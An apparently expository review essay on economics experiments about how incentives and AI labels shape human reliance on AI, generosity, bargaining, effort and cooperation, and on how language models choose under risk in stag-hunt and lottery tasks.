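### Paying people to work without the AI

The experiment in *When Thinking Pays Off* aimed instead to make people rely on AI less. The researchers gave 180 US residents five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, participants saw the AI's answer and a rough indication of its confidence. They could accept the answer or sort the photograph themselves on a second screen, which listed all 16 categories. The second screen didn't show the AI's answer, but participants could easily remember it.

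Each participant worked under one of three payment rules:

- No bonus: 6p for each correct answer.
- General bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 3p if the person had chosen to solve the image.
- Targeted bonus: 3p for each correct answer, plus 6p if the person had chosen to solve an image on which the AI had low confidence.

Under each rule, a person could earn at most £1.80 from these payments, which implies that 15 of the 30 images carried the targeted bonus. To show what the rules reward, the table gives the average earnings per image for a hypothetical person who is right 60% of the time, ignoring the time she spends.

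| Image | Rule | Accept the AI's answer | Solve honestly | Choose "solve" and copy the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is confident and right 90% of the time | No bonus | 5.4p | 3.6p | 5.4p |
| | General bonus | 2.7p | 3.6p | 5.4p |
| | Targeted bonus | 2.7p | 1.8p | 2.7p |
| AI is unsure and right 40% of the time | No bonus | 2.4p | 3.6p | 2.4p |
| | General bonus | 1.2p | 3.6p | 2.4p |
| | Targeted bonus | 1.2p | 5.4p | 3.6p |

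With no bonus, she earns most by giving whichever answer is more likely to be right. With the general bonus, openly accepting the AI's answer never earns her the most. On the first image, she earns more by solving it honestly than by accepting the AI's answer, although she is much less accurate than the AI. She earns most by pretending to solve the image and copying the AI. The targeted bonus removes this incentive when the AI is confident, but when the AI is unsure, she can still earn three times as much by copying its answer as by openly accepting it.

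The participants responded to these rewards:

| | No bonus | General bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Some of the matching answers were honest, since people who work out what an image shows will often agree with a correct AI. Even when there was no bonus, 17.3% of answers matched in this way. But participants also described gaming the rule. One wrote, "I would tend to solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus", even when the AI was correct.

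The fall in reliance is smaller than it looks. The researchers counted people as relying on the AI only if they openly accepted its answer, and this share fell by 31 to 38 percentage points. If we also count cases in which people chose to solve the image themselves and gave the same answer as the AI, the fall is only about 7 to 16 points. The exact figure depends on the bonus and on whether the rate of matching answers refers to all images or only to those that people chose to solve.

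The same problem affects the finding that the bonuses created under-reliance. The researchers had picked ten images on which the AI did better than people, ten on which people did better, and ten on which they did equally well:

| Images | Measure | No bonus | General bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI better | Accepted the AI's answer | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| | Accuracy | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
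| Equally good | Accepted the AI's answer | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
| | Accuracy | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |
| People better | Accepted the AI's answer | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| | Accuracy | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |

(The overall acceptance rates differ from the averages of these figures, probably because the researchers gave more weight to participants who behaved consistently and completed more images.)

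On images where the AI was better, people with a bonus accepted its answer much less often, which *When Thinking Pays Off* calls under-reliance. But their accuracy on those images went up, and it should have gone down if they were rejecting better advice. Many of them probably reached the AI's answer without accepting it directly, either by copying it or by working it out. This took them longer, but it is not evidence that they rejected good advice.

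The paper presents the targeted bonus as the better design, mainly because accuracy rose by about 7 points where people were better than the AI. It reports both this gain and the overall changes in accuracy as statistically significant. But the overall changes are about a tenth of a standard deviation, which chance could normally easily produce in groups of 60. An ordinary test would need about 7,000 people per group to produce the reported test statistics from differences that small. The weighting seems to have made the results look far more certain than they are. By an ordinary test, even the gain where people were better could be due to chance, but the drop in open acceptance is much too large for that.

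It is also doubtful that the targeting caused the improvement. Accuracy on images with the targeted bonus was 53.7%, compared with 52.4% for people who saw the same images under the no-bonus rule. On the other images, it was 79.6%, compared with 78.6%. The gains are almost the same size, although the paper treats only the first as real.

Participants offered the targeted bonus also reported a higher mental load and completed fewer images. Multiplying accuracy by the number completed gives about 16.3 correct answers per person with no bonus, 17.0 with the general bonus and 15.4 with the targeted one. The targeted bonus therefore produced the highest accuracy but the fewest correct answers in the five minutes.

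### When the pay conflicts with the advice

In these experiments people earned more by being right, even if some also earned more by avoiding the AI. But doctors sometimes earn more by giving unnecessary treatment. Wang, Wei and Xue (2024), in *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, studied what happens when an AI advises against the more profitable choice. They gave 120 medical students in China 20 exam questions, each describing a patient and listing five medicines. Only one medicine was right, but students could prescribe two. The researchers donated the patient's payoff to a charity for children with leukaemia and cancer, so the choices had a real effect on someone else.

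Forty students worked under each of three rules, which paid these amounts in yuan per question:

| Prescription | Fixed pay | Pay per medicine | Pay aligned with the patient | Patient's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The right medicine only | 3 | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| The right one and a wrong one | 3 | 4 | 4.5 | 6 |
| One wrong medicine | 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Two wrong medicines | 3 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A student torn between two medicines could reasonably prescribe both. The second gains the patient 4 yuan if it is the right one and costs the patient 2 yuan otherwise, so it is worth adding if it has more than a one-in-three chance of being right. Aligned pay gives the student the same threshold, but when she is paid per medicine, a second one always earns her 2 yuan, however unlikely it is to help.

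After their first choice, students saw ChatGPT's recommendation of a single medicine, with an explanation, and could change their prescription. Their payoffs depended on either the first or the second set of choices, selected at random.

| Before and after the advice | Fixed pay | Pay per medicine | Pay aligned with the patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prescribed two medicines | 24.3% → 16.0% | 58.1% → 42.9% | 26.0% → 9.8% |
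| Prescribed only the right medicine | 41.1% → 64.3% | 24.3% → 45.3% | 48.3% → 69.1% |
| Patient's average payoff, in yuan | 4.89 → 6.32 | 4.87 → 6.09 | 5.45 → 6.46 |

The students followed ChatGPT's advice about equally often under all three rules, changing their prescriptions in line with it on 48.9% of questions with fixed pay, 47.3% with pay per medicine and 48.1% with aligned pay. But a student who added ChatGPT's medicine to her own counted as following the advice, although ChatGPT had recommended only one. Students paid per medicine could therefore use the AI to find the right drug and still collect 2 yuan for a second one. They kept overprescribing, even though they relied on the AI about as much as the other students by this measure.

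The advice seems to have reduced overtreatment caused by doubt, since a student who is no longer unsure which of two drugs to choose has no medical reason to prescribe both. The advice had much less effect on overtreatment caused by pay. After seeing it, students paid per medicine still prescribed two drugs more than four times as often as students with aligned pay.

When the researchers tested ChatGPT on the exam's question bank, it was right about 74% of the time. If it did equally well on these 20 questions, a student who always prescribed only ChatGPT's choice would have earned the patient about 6.44 yuan per question. Students with aligned pay earned the patient about as much, while the others earned the patient less.

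Wang and colleagues conclude that AI reduces overtreatment most when doctors' and patients' interests are aligned. The evidence for this is weak, since the reduction in overtreatment with aligned pay was only marginally different from the reduction with fixed pay. Every student also saw the AI's advice before choosing again, so some of the improvement may come from reconsidering the choice. Students with aligned pay also earned more, an average of 124 yuan compared with about 95 in the other groups.

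The results for fixed pay are encouraging, however. These students earned nothing extra for helping the patient, but the share of their prescriptions that included the right medicine rose from 56.3% to 77.3%, about the same as with aligned pay (77.5%). Using the advice took little effort and did not reduce their pay.

### Why paying for independence is not paying for judgment

A person working with an AI shows good judgment by knowing when to accept its answer and when to reject it. Paying for correct answers rewards this judgment because a correct answer earns the same amount whoever produced it. But the pay may not make checking worth the effort, especially when the AI is usually right. A bonus for independence is meant to compensate for that effort by paying more for a correct answer if it comes from the person. The problem is that people who correctly judge the AI to be better earn less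 if they openly rely on it, and can still get the bonus by secretly copying its answer.

The employer would like to pay for thinking but can observe only what people click. Tying the bonus to the AI's confidence helps if the confidence is accurate, but it still rewards a person for choosing to solve an image rather than for finding a mistake. A bonus for catching planted errors, which Yin and colleagues propose, comes closer to rewarding judgment because nobody can earn it by copying the AI. Workers might still overrule correct answers in the hope of catching a planted error, so false corrections would have to reduce their pay.

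## Experiments that vary what the machine earns

Researchers can also keep a person's pay the same and vary who receives the machine's earnings. Many experiments on cooperation assign earnings to a machine player as if it were a person. This money may go to a real person, to the experimenter or to nobody. If people treat the machine differently depending on who receives its earnings, they care about who bears the consequences as well as what kind of partner they have.

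### Who gets the machine's money

*Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines* (von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis, 2023) reviewed 160 studies of people playing with machines and found that 132 gave participants no information about the machine's earnings. The other 28 used four different arrangements between them.

They then compared all of these arrangements in one online experiment with 1,198 people in the United States, 899 of whom made decisions. Some played with another person and the rest with a computer program. What participants read about the program's earnings depended on their group: another participant would receive them, the programmer would, the machine would keep them, or nobody would get them. One group read nothing about the earnings at all. (The programmer was one of the researchers, who put the money back into the research budget.)

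A third of the deciders played a dictator game, in which one player divides money and the other has no say. They made 30 choices between two divisions, one of which always paid them more. The others played a reciprocity game, in which the partner moved first and either chose a fixed division or let the participant choose between two others. Letting the participant choose was kind if the partner gave up a higher payoff by doing so. The program's first moves imitated those of people. In both games, one of the 30 rounds counted for real money.

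The table shows how often participants chose the division that paid them less, across both games.

| Who received the partner's earnings | Earlier studies using this arrangement | Generous choices |
|---|---|---|
| The partner, a person | – | 29.9% |
| Another participant, behind a machine | 7 | 24.3% |
| The programmer, behind a machine | 2 | 23.5% |
| The machine itself | 14 | 13.4% |
| Nobody | 5 | 9.4% |
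| Not stated | 132 | 14.5% |

People were much more generous to a machine when told that a human would receive its money, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Social Preferences Towards Machines and Humans*. In the dictator game, naming another participant as the recipient almost doubled people's willingness to share compared with saying nothing. It made no significant difference whether the money went to the programmer or to someone who had done nothing to earn it.

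Across both games, telling people that another participant would receive the machine's earnings closed almost two-thirds of the gap in generosity between an unexplained machine and a human partner. Some of the gap remained even though a real participant got the money in both cases, so putting a machine between giver and receiver seems to reduce generosity a little.

To estimate how much participants cared about their partner's earnings, the researchers assumed that each person puts a weight *w* on the partner's payoff and 1 − *w* on her own. She will then give up as much as *w*/(1 − *w*) pounds to raise the partner's payoff by £1. Among participants earning more than their partner, *w* was 0.35 for a human partner, so they would give up a little over 50p. For a machine with a human beneficiary, *w* was about 0.25, so they would give up just over 30p. For the other machines, *w* was close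 to zero. Participants earning less than their partner would give up almost nothing for either a human or a machine.

Kindness worked in a similar way. After a partner treated them well, participants cared more about its payoff if the partner was a human or a machine whose earnings went to a person. A machine's kind move had no such effect when no person benefited from its earnings or when the instructions did not say whether anyone did.

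The researchers also sorted participants into types and classed 55% of those in the "nobody" group as spiteful, compared with 11% of those with a human partner. But very few people in the "nobody" group gave up money to reduce the machine's payoff, so most of the "spiteful" participants probably just took the larger sum each time. If nobody will receive the machine's share, taking the larger sum hurts nobody, and a generous choice gives up money without benefiting anyone.

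### What people assume when nobody tells them

Participants who read nothing about the machine's earnings behaved almost exactly like those who read that the machine would keep its earnings. After the game, they wrote where they thought the money went, and the most common answer (41.9%) was that nobody received it. When the researchers then showed the same instructions to 150 new people who did not play, only 18.2% gave that answer.

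Von Schenk and colleagues conclude that the players' beliefs were self-serving. A player who keeps most of the money can feel better about it if she believes the machine's share would have gone to nobody, whereas someone who only reads the instructions has nothing to justify. But the players reported their beliefs after choosing, so the belief may have been an excuse they found later rather than a cause of their selfishness.

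The players' beliefs may also have differed less from the non-players' than these percentages suggest. Only 3.8% of players thought the experimenter kept the money, compared with 21.4% of non-players. But if nobody is paid the money, the experimenter keeps it, so "nobody" and "the experimenter" describe much the same outcome. The two answers together make up 45.7% of players' responses and 39.6% of non-players', a difference that could easily be due to chance. Much of the self-serving shift may therefore lie in how people described the outcome. "Nobody gets it" is a more comfortable thought than "the researchers get it", though neither involves taking money from a fellow participant.

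Either way, the results of 132 earlier studies are hard to interpret because the studies did not specify what the machine earned. For example, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments in which people cooperated less with an AI agent than with another human. We can't call such a result a bias against machines without knowing what the participants believed about the AI's earnings. If they thought that nobody bore the AI's losses, they could have exploited it without disliking machines. Von Schenk and colleagues raise the same problem with experiments in which people cooperated less once they knew that their partner was a machine, because those participants were also told nothing about its earnings.

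People often use AI systems without knowing who profits, and experiments that leave the payoff unstated resemble ordinary life in this respect. Von Schenk and colleagues asked two chatbots whether to buy their premium versions. Replika, a companion app, encouraged the purchase and presented itself as the beneficiary. ChatGPT replied that the payment would not benefit it personally, but did not mention that OpenAI would receive the money.

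### When the "AI" players were people

*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) shows what an AI label can cost a person. The experiment analysed 2,234 people who bargained online in groups of three. In each of ten rounds, a group had up to two minutes to divide 12 points. Any two players could make a deal without the third, and the deal became final if they held it for ten seconds. Each point was worth 25.5p at the start of the round and lost value steadily until it was worth nothing, so delay reduced what the group could earn.

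The screen labelled each opponent "Human" or "AI", but people made every decision. Each person kept their own bonus, which was based on one randomly chosen round. Players could not see their own label, so those labelled AI did not know that the others saw them that way. Only about 9% of participants said afterwards that they had doubted whether the AI players were real AI systems.

In groups with both labels, players labelled AI earned an average of £0.725 per round, about 15p (18%) less than the £0.879 earned by those labelled Human. Part of the gap arose because other players included them in fewer final agreements (83.5%, compared with 88.2% for Human-labelled players). But about 71% of it came from worse terms in the deals that included them. Even when all three players agreed, those labelled AI received about 12p less.

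The difference appeared in the opening offers. When players labelled Human faced one opponent with each label, they first offered 3.3 points to the one labelled Human and 2.4 to the one labelled AI. Players labelled AI made nearly the same distinction, which is unsurprising because they also thought of themselves as human. The gap was about 22p when two of the three players had the Human label and 12p when only one did.

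People did not clearly gain by choosing an AI as a partner. In two-player deals, they kept an average of 5.37 points with a partner labelled "AI" and 5.26 with one labelled "Human", a difference that could be due to chance.

Half of the groups read that some players might be AI agents trained on human play, while the other half read that some players might have delegated their decisions to such an agent. Godazgar and colleagues expected the second description to reduce the penalty because the AI would then be acting for a person. The description made almost no difference: the gap was 16.0p when the AI seemed autonomous and 14.8p when it seemed to act for someone.

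### Why a human beneficiary helped in one experiment and not the other

In the experiment by von Schenk and colleagues, people were considerably more generous to a machine when a human received its earnings. One likely reason the bargaining experiment had a different result is the wording. Von Schenk and colleagues told participants that another person would receive the machine's earnings. In the bargaining experiment, participants who read the description of delegation learned who had handed over the decisions, but not who would get the money. Most could have worked out that a player who delegates keeps the winnings, but it was in their interest not to think about it, and the beliefs that von Schenk and colleagues collected suggest that people readily avoid such thoughts. The description of autonomous agents did not specify who got the money either, so participants in both halves of the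 experiment may have made similar assumptions.

The games also differ in what a player needs to know about the partner. A dictator only has to decide how much she cares about whoever gets the money. In bargaining, she must also guess what the partner will accept. If people expect an AI to settle for less, they have a selfish reason to start with a low offer, whoever receives the AI's share. Both descriptions presented an AI as the decision-maker, so this expectation would have been the same under each. Godazgar and colleagues did not measure what players expected, and they leave open whether the low offers reflect strategy, a lower standard of fairness or both.

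However, bargaining alone is unlikely to explain the result. Godazgar and colleagues cite two earlier bargaining studies as evidence that people may respond better to an AI when they understand that a human benefits from its earnings. This makes the vague wording about who receives the money a more plausible explanation. Researchers could test it by repeating the three-player game with one added sentence that makes this clear.

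The experiment also cannot rule out a moderate benefit from delegation. Its estimates are compatible with a gap up to 8p smaller than with autonomous agents, a reduction of about half, or up to 7p larger. In the other experiment, a human beneficiary did not remove the whole penalty either, as people were still less generous than to a partner they dealt with directly.

The participants labelled AI had as much money at stake as everyone else, but they lost money because the others saw that label. Someone who sends an AI to negotiate for her therefore risks having other people treat it as if no person had a stake in the outcome.

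### Working less hard beside a robot

A partner without stakes can also affect how hard people work. Corgnet, Hernán-González and Mateo (2019), in *Rac(g)e Against the Machine?*, set up a small assembly line at a US university. Three workers took turns filling in their own colour on a grid of 49 squares, with 12 seconds each. Each correct square earned one cent and each wrong one cost a cent. In some groups, one of the three workers was a "robot", a computer program that made as many mistakes and left as many squares empty as the average person.

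Half of the 192 participants earned a piece rate, so each received the value of their own work. The other half earned team pay, so each received a third of what all three workers produced. Both rules stayed the same when a robot replaced a human.

People with a robot in their group produced about 8 cents less in each five-minute period, or roughly 2% of a perfect score. The drop was 9.6 cents with team pay and 7.5 cents with a piece rate. In both the working paper and the published version, *Peer effects in an automated world* (2023), Corgnet and colleagues emphasise that the effect was stronger with team pay. But the difference between 9.6 and 7.5 cents in the working paper is far too small to support that conclusion. Their tests of why people worked less provide better evidence that the pay rule matters.

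They tested three explanations, each of which predicts an effect under only one of the pay rules:

- Altruism: with team pay, every extra cent a worker produces gives each coworker a third of a cent. In an all-human group, two other people benefit. With a robot in the group, only one does, so a worker who cares about others has less reason to try. With a piece rate, nobody else benefits in either case.
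- Envy: with a piece rate, workers who hate to earn less than others try to keep up with human coworkers, but they may not mind falling behind a robot. With team pay everyone earns the same, so there is nothing to envy.
- Social pressure: with team pay, a worker may not want the next person in line to see her reducing that person's pay. A robot cannot make her feel this, and with a piece rate her work does not affect anyone's pay but her own.

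The researchers identified altruistic and envious workers with a short test at the end, in which participants divided money between themselves and someone else. To study social pressure, they compared people in the second position who had a robot after them with those who had a human after them. The table shows how much a robot changed production in each case.

| Explanation | Effect predicted | No effect predicted |
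|---|---|---|
| Altruism | Altruists with team pay: −15.8 cents | Other workers with team pay: −6.0 cents |
| Envy | Envious workers with a piece rate: −18.6 cents | Other workers with a piece rate: +0.2 cents |
| Social pressure | Robot next in line, team pay: −35.5 cents | Robot next in line, piece rate: −5.4 cents |

All three figures in the middle column are statistically significant and none on the right is, but this does not establish that the two columns differ. The difference between the altruists and the other workers could be due to chance, and the evidence for envy is borderline.

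The effect of social pressure is the clearest, although the figure for team pay comes from only 68 periods of work. The comparison also changes both neighbours at once, because in a group with one robot, a person in the second position who has a human after her must have the robot before her. But the same swap made little difference under a piece rate, which suggests that the robot's place in line is not a problem in itself.

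Participants rated their mood three times during the experiment, and working with a robot made no significant difference to how pleased, tense or in control they felt, so dislike of robots does not seem to be the cause. The researchers conclude that people were indifferent to the robot and lost the extra motivation that human company provides.

People did slightly less even though the robot did its own share of the work and offered nobody any advice, so this is a different problem from over-reliance. Such a change may also do harm beyond reducing effort. *Super Mario Meets AI* describes a laboratory experiment with a Nintendo Switch game in which teams did worse after an automated player replaced a human one, even though the AI was better at the task than people were.

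### Punishing a partner that loses nothing

People often sustain cooperation by rewarding those who contribute and punishing those who don't. Both seem pointless if the partner has nothing to gain or lose. Makovi, Bonnefon and colleagues (2025), in *Rewards and punishments help humans overcome biases against cooperation partners*, tested whether these incentives could still make people cooperate with machines as much as with humans.

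In groups of four, 1,988 people played 20 rounds of a public goods game. Each round, every player received 20 units, worth 10 cents in total, and decided how many to put into a common pot. The researchers multiplied the pot by 1.6 and divided it equally. Each unit contributed returned 0.4 units to every player, so the contributor lost 0.6 and the other three gained 1.2 between them. As in the bargaining experiment, every player was human, but players in some groups read that their three partners were machines. If nobody receives what the machines earn, those 1.2 units benefit no one, and contributing makes sense only if it leads the machines to contribute more later.

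In some groups, players could also spend 4 units after each round to give another player 12, to take 12 away, or to do either. The table shows how many more units people contributed when they thought their partners were human.

| What players could see and do | Extra contribution to human partners (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| See only the total contributed | 2.4 to 4.0 |
| See what each player contributed | 1.5 to 5.8 |
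| Also reward | 2.2 to 5.9 |
| Also punish | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Also reward or punish | −1.5 to 2.3 |

Rewards and punishments each raised contributions to both kinds of partner, but players still contributed more to one kind than the other. This gap disappeared, or became too small to detect, only when players could both reward and punish.

The gap closed partly because people became more generous to machines, and perhaps partly because they became less generous to humans. Compared with groups that had only one of the two options, groups with both contributed 1.8 units more when they thought they were playing with machines. They contributed 1 unit less when they thought they were playing with humans, though that difference could be chance. If it is real, it accounts for about a third of the improvement. Makovi and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two options only where equal treatment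 of humans and machines is itself the goal. Where people mostly deal with other people, they suggest that rewards alone may be better.

Players hardly ever used punishment. They punished partners they took for machines in about 4% of the cases where they could, and partners they took for humans in 2% or 3%. They were much more willing to reward, even though they had to pay to give points. With only rewards available, they rewarded supposed humans 73% of the time and supposed machines 47%.

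This makes more sense if they expected the program to respond. Punishing a person can change her behaviour, and it can also satisfy a wish to see her suffer for what she did. A machine with no stakes cannot suffer a loss, so punishment can only affect its behaviour. How it responds depends on its objective. A program built to maximise its score might contribute more after losing 12 units, while one with a fixed strategy would carry on as before. Makovi and colleagues see an advantage in punishing machines because people do not expect them to feel resentment or take revenge.

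In this experiment, however, punishment seems to have worked mainly on the participants, who did have something to lose. When only rewards were available, people who thought their partners were machines tended to contribute less after receiving two or three rewards, as if testing whether they could get the same rewards for less. People who thought their partners were human kept their contributions steady. When the supposed machines could also punish, this decline disappeared. Makovi and colleagues found the pattern only after looking at the data and offer it as a possible explanation that still needs testing.

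If they are right, a machine's lack of stakes need not prevent cooperation, as long as it can penalize a person who takes advantage of it. The experiment cannot show whether an AI agent would behave better if it had a deposit to lose, because all the "machines" were people with their own money in the game.

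## Risk-taking by AI agents and by the people who play beside them

A real AI agent wins and loses nothing, unlike the human players whom Makovi and colleagues presented as machines. Some therefore expect it to take different risks and to change the risks that people take beside it. An AI can make a team's decisions riskier by choosing the risky option itself or by encouraging a person to choose it. A person may also take more risk because she expects the AI to protect her, whatever it actually does.

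### The stag hunt

The stag hunt is a game about relying on a partner. Two hunters decide separately whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, but either can catch a hare alone. The table shows the payoffs used in *The Role of Responsibility in Strategic Risk-Taking* (Charness and Jackson, 2007).

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| You hunt stag | 9 each | 1 for you, 8 for the partner |
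| You hunt hare | 8 for you, 1 for the partner | 8 each |

If the partner hunts stag with probability *p*, hunting stag is worth 9*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 8*p* on average, while hunting hare is always worth 8. Hunting stag is therefore at least as good as hunting hare only if 1 + 8*p* ≥ 8, or *p* ≥ 7/8. The threshold is high because, compared with hunting hare, a player gains only 1 by hunting stag with the partner and loses 7 by hunting it alone.

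The experiment had 96 participants at the University of California, Santa Barbara. They saw a small network and decided whether to add a link to it. They never read the words "stag" and "hare". Each point was worth 30 cents. Everyone played 15 rounds against the same opponent for their own earnings. In another 15 rounds, half of the participants decided for a pair, in which a silent, anonymous teammate received the same payoff.

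People made the risky choice 61.2% of the time when they played for themselves and 43.9% of the time when they played for a pair. Of the 48 people who played both ways, 32 took about the same risk in each, 14 took considerably less for the pair and two took considerably more.

The decider's own stake was identical in both versions, so the caution must have come from having someone else's money depend on the choice. Charness and Jackson suggest three reasons. People may want to avoid blame, even from a stranger who cannot complain. They may think they like risk more than the average person does. Or they may have learned that anyone responsible for others should be careful. Choosing hare can also reflect doubt about the opponent as well as dislike of risk, because a decider who expects the other decider to be cautious has a good reason to be cautious too.

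The caution did not help the teammates. Players earned an average of about 7.9 points a round when they decided for a pair, compared with 8.2 when they played for themselves. They would have earned 8 if everyone had hunted hare.

In a more recent experiment, reported in *I Choose For You*, Agranov, Echenique and Saito (2026) designed choices in which helping another person cost the decider money. The most common pattern was again more caution for others than for oneself, though people varied a good deal. Some earlier studies have found the opposite, so extra caution for others is only a tendency.

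### A language model that took more risk for others

DeAngelo, McCannon and Wyatt (2026), in *The Role of Responsibility in AI's Strategic Risk-Taking*, repeated the game with GPT-4o-mini, a small model that OpenAI released in July 2024. Two copies played each other for 15 rounds, and each prompt included a summary of the earlier rounds. In the pair version, the prompt also described a teammate, who did not exist.

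The model chose stag 61.1% of the time when it played for itself, almost exactly as often as people did. When it played for a pair, the rate rose to 76.0%, whereas among people it fell. The two copies nearly always settled on the same option and stayed with it, so the 15,000 choices in each version are closer to 500 independent observations, one per session. Even so, the difference between the two versions is too large to be due to chance.

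Having nothing to lose may not fully explain why an AI system takes risks with other people's payoffs, since the wording of the game may also matter. DeAngelo and colleagues tested this by changing the wording while keeping the payoffs the same. In one version, they replaced "stag" and "hare" with "Option A" and "Option B". In others, they kept the names and added a short line telling the model who it was, such as "You are a woman". The table shows how often the model made the risky choice.

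| Version of the prompt | Playing for itself | Playing for a pair |
|---|---|---|
| Stag and hare, no persona | 61.1% | 76.0% |
| Option A and Option B | 1.1% | 3.1% |
| Man | 78.7% | 55.6% |
| Woman | 63.3% | 17.5% |
| 75-year-old | 73.7% | 42.9% |
| Introvert | 12.9% | 4.2% |
| Extrovert | 100% | 88.1% |
| Competitive person | 17.9% | 89.3% |

The effect of responsibility reversed for five of these personas and grew much larger for the competitive one. For a seventh persona, a 25-year-old, the effect was too small to distinguish from chance. Without the animal names, the effect barely kept its direction. The model's 139 risky choices for a pair could have come from as few as five of the 150 sessions, and its 48 for itself from as few as two, so the increase may be noise.

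The model had nothing at stake in any version, yet it made the risky choice anywhere from 1% to 100% of the time. Since the stakes never changed, the wording must have caused the differences. DeAngelo and colleagues note that the personas' choices matched social expectations, such as more caution from a "woman" who was responsible for someone else. In the original experiment with people, however, gender did not predict who became more careful, so the model may have reproduced a stereotype that did not fit the human players.

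The animal names probably matter because they suggest what the other player will do. Texts about the stag hunt usually present stag as the cooperative choice. In *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025), language models that could message each other settled on "stag" as their signal, using the word in 73% of messages in cooperative rounds. The safe option pays more unless a player is at least seven-eighths sure of its partner, and a player that sees only "Option A" has less reason to be that sure. The fall to 1% could therefore reflect a different guess about the partner rather than a change in attitude to risk.

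Newer models also respond to information about their partner. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that they hunted stag at high rates by default, but less often after reading that their partner was dissimilar to them. Claude's behavior changed the most, but it hunted stag at least half the time even when the stated similarity was zero.

GPT-4o-mini also played against a random number generator. When the generator chose stag half the time, hunting stag was worth an average of 1 + 8 × 0.5 = 5 points, 3 fewer than hunting hare. The model still hunted stag in 36% of rounds when playing for itself and 38% when playing for a pair. When the generator chose stag seven times out of eight, the two options were worth the same on average, and the model hunted stag in 74% of rounds for itself and 88% for a pair. DeAngelo and colleagues note that 88% closely matches the generator's rate, but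 matching it gave the model no advantage, because any rate would have had the same average score. The model's choices look more like imitation of its partner than a calculation of risk.

### What newer models choose

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on a simpler problem with no partner to predict. Each model chose between a sure number of tokens and a gamble with even odds, worth 10 tokens on average. The researchers varied the sure amount to find each model's certainty equivalent, the amount at which it switched from the gamble to the sure tokens. Because the offers rose in steps, a model that always picked the higher average had a certainty equivalent of about 9.5. A lower value means more caution.

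The prompts asked each model to decide for itself, for a person or for another AI:

| Model | For itself | For a person | For another AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 9.10 | 7.98 | 9.48 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9.50 | 9.48 | 9.50 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.50 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 9.50 | 9.10 | 9.50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.44 | 9.58 | 9.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.64 | 9.46 | 9.50 |
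| Kimi K3 | 9.60 | 7.76 | 9.18 |
| GLM-5.2 | 9.50 | 8.34 | 9.58 |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.50 | 9.50 | 9.58 |

Five of the nine models were clearly more careful with a person's tokens than with their own, and the other four made no meaningful distinction. This pattern is the opposite of what GPT-4o-mini did in the stag hunt and closer to what people did. However, the prompts asked the models to estimate what the person would want, so a model that has learned that people tend to dislike risk would choose more safely even without a sense of responsibility.

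Mikaelson and colleagues then told the models that the tokens would have consequences. For an AI, the total would determine either how many extra processor cores it received or how strongly its future answers would be steered towards helpful behaviour. For a person, each token was worth $10. Of the 42 comparisons that passed the quality checks, 20 showed a reliable change, 18 of them towards the sure amount.

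The models responded to different stakes. Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3 became more careful when the tokens would bring them processor cores or steering. Gemini 3.8 Flash responded only to money for a person, and GPT-5.6 Sol did not respond to any of the stakes. Nobody delivered any cores, steering or money, and the prompts did not try to convince the models that anyone would. Describing stakes to a model can therefore change its choices, but these results cannot show how a model would act if it really had a deposit to lose.

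The size of the sums mattered too. In another test, the gamble paid either half or one and a half times its average value, which ranged from $10 to $10 million. Llama 4 Maverick and Qwen3-8B stayed close to the average at every size. The other four models became more cautious as the sums grew:

- GPT-5.6 Sol gave up nothing for certainty at $10 and about 8% at $10 million.
- Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 went from about 5% to about 15%.
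- Claude Sonnet 5 went from 10% to 24%.

At the top of the range, Opus 5 would therefore take a certain $8.5 million over an even chance of $5 million or $15 million. The money was not real, yet these models still did the opposite of what one would expect from an agent that gambles because others bear the losses. They may have learned to be more careful as the sums grow from text about people, who tend to do the same, or from training that rewards caution when the consequences are serious. Mikaelson and colleagues leave both explanations open.

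### Why the generation of the model matters

Earlier OpenAI models were more cautious than recent ones. When the gamble paid 20 tokens or nothing, GPT-4.1's certainty equivalent was 7.57, GPT-5.1's was 9.29 and GPT-5.6's was 9.49. *Can Large Language Models Capture Human Risk Preferences?* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also found that the two models tested were more risk-averse than human participants. All of these systems had equally little at stake, so something other than stakes must explain the change in caution.

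Mikaelson and colleagues think that newer models increasingly calculate the average payoff of each option and pick the larger. Most older models could also do this calculation, but they more often chose based on the story instead. When GPT-4o picked the option with the higher average, it ignored the story in 35% of its explanations, compared with 93% for GPT-5.6. Adding a story or a beneficiary shifted GPT-4o's choices in ten of the 21 situations tested and GPT-5.6's in one. This fits with how easily a persona or an animal's name swayed GPT-4o-mini, which belongs to the same generation as GPT-4o.

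Other studies have found similar results. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (Lu, Dhanda and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4o cooperated too much and responded little to incentives, while o3-mini, a model trained to reason before answering, came closer to maximising its payoff. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), the reasoning model Qwen3 showed little sign of loss aversion. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) describes such regularities as stable "personalities" that differ between models and generations. However, a model that repeats the same calculation would look just as stable, and it could behave quite differently when a problem can't be reduced to a calculation.

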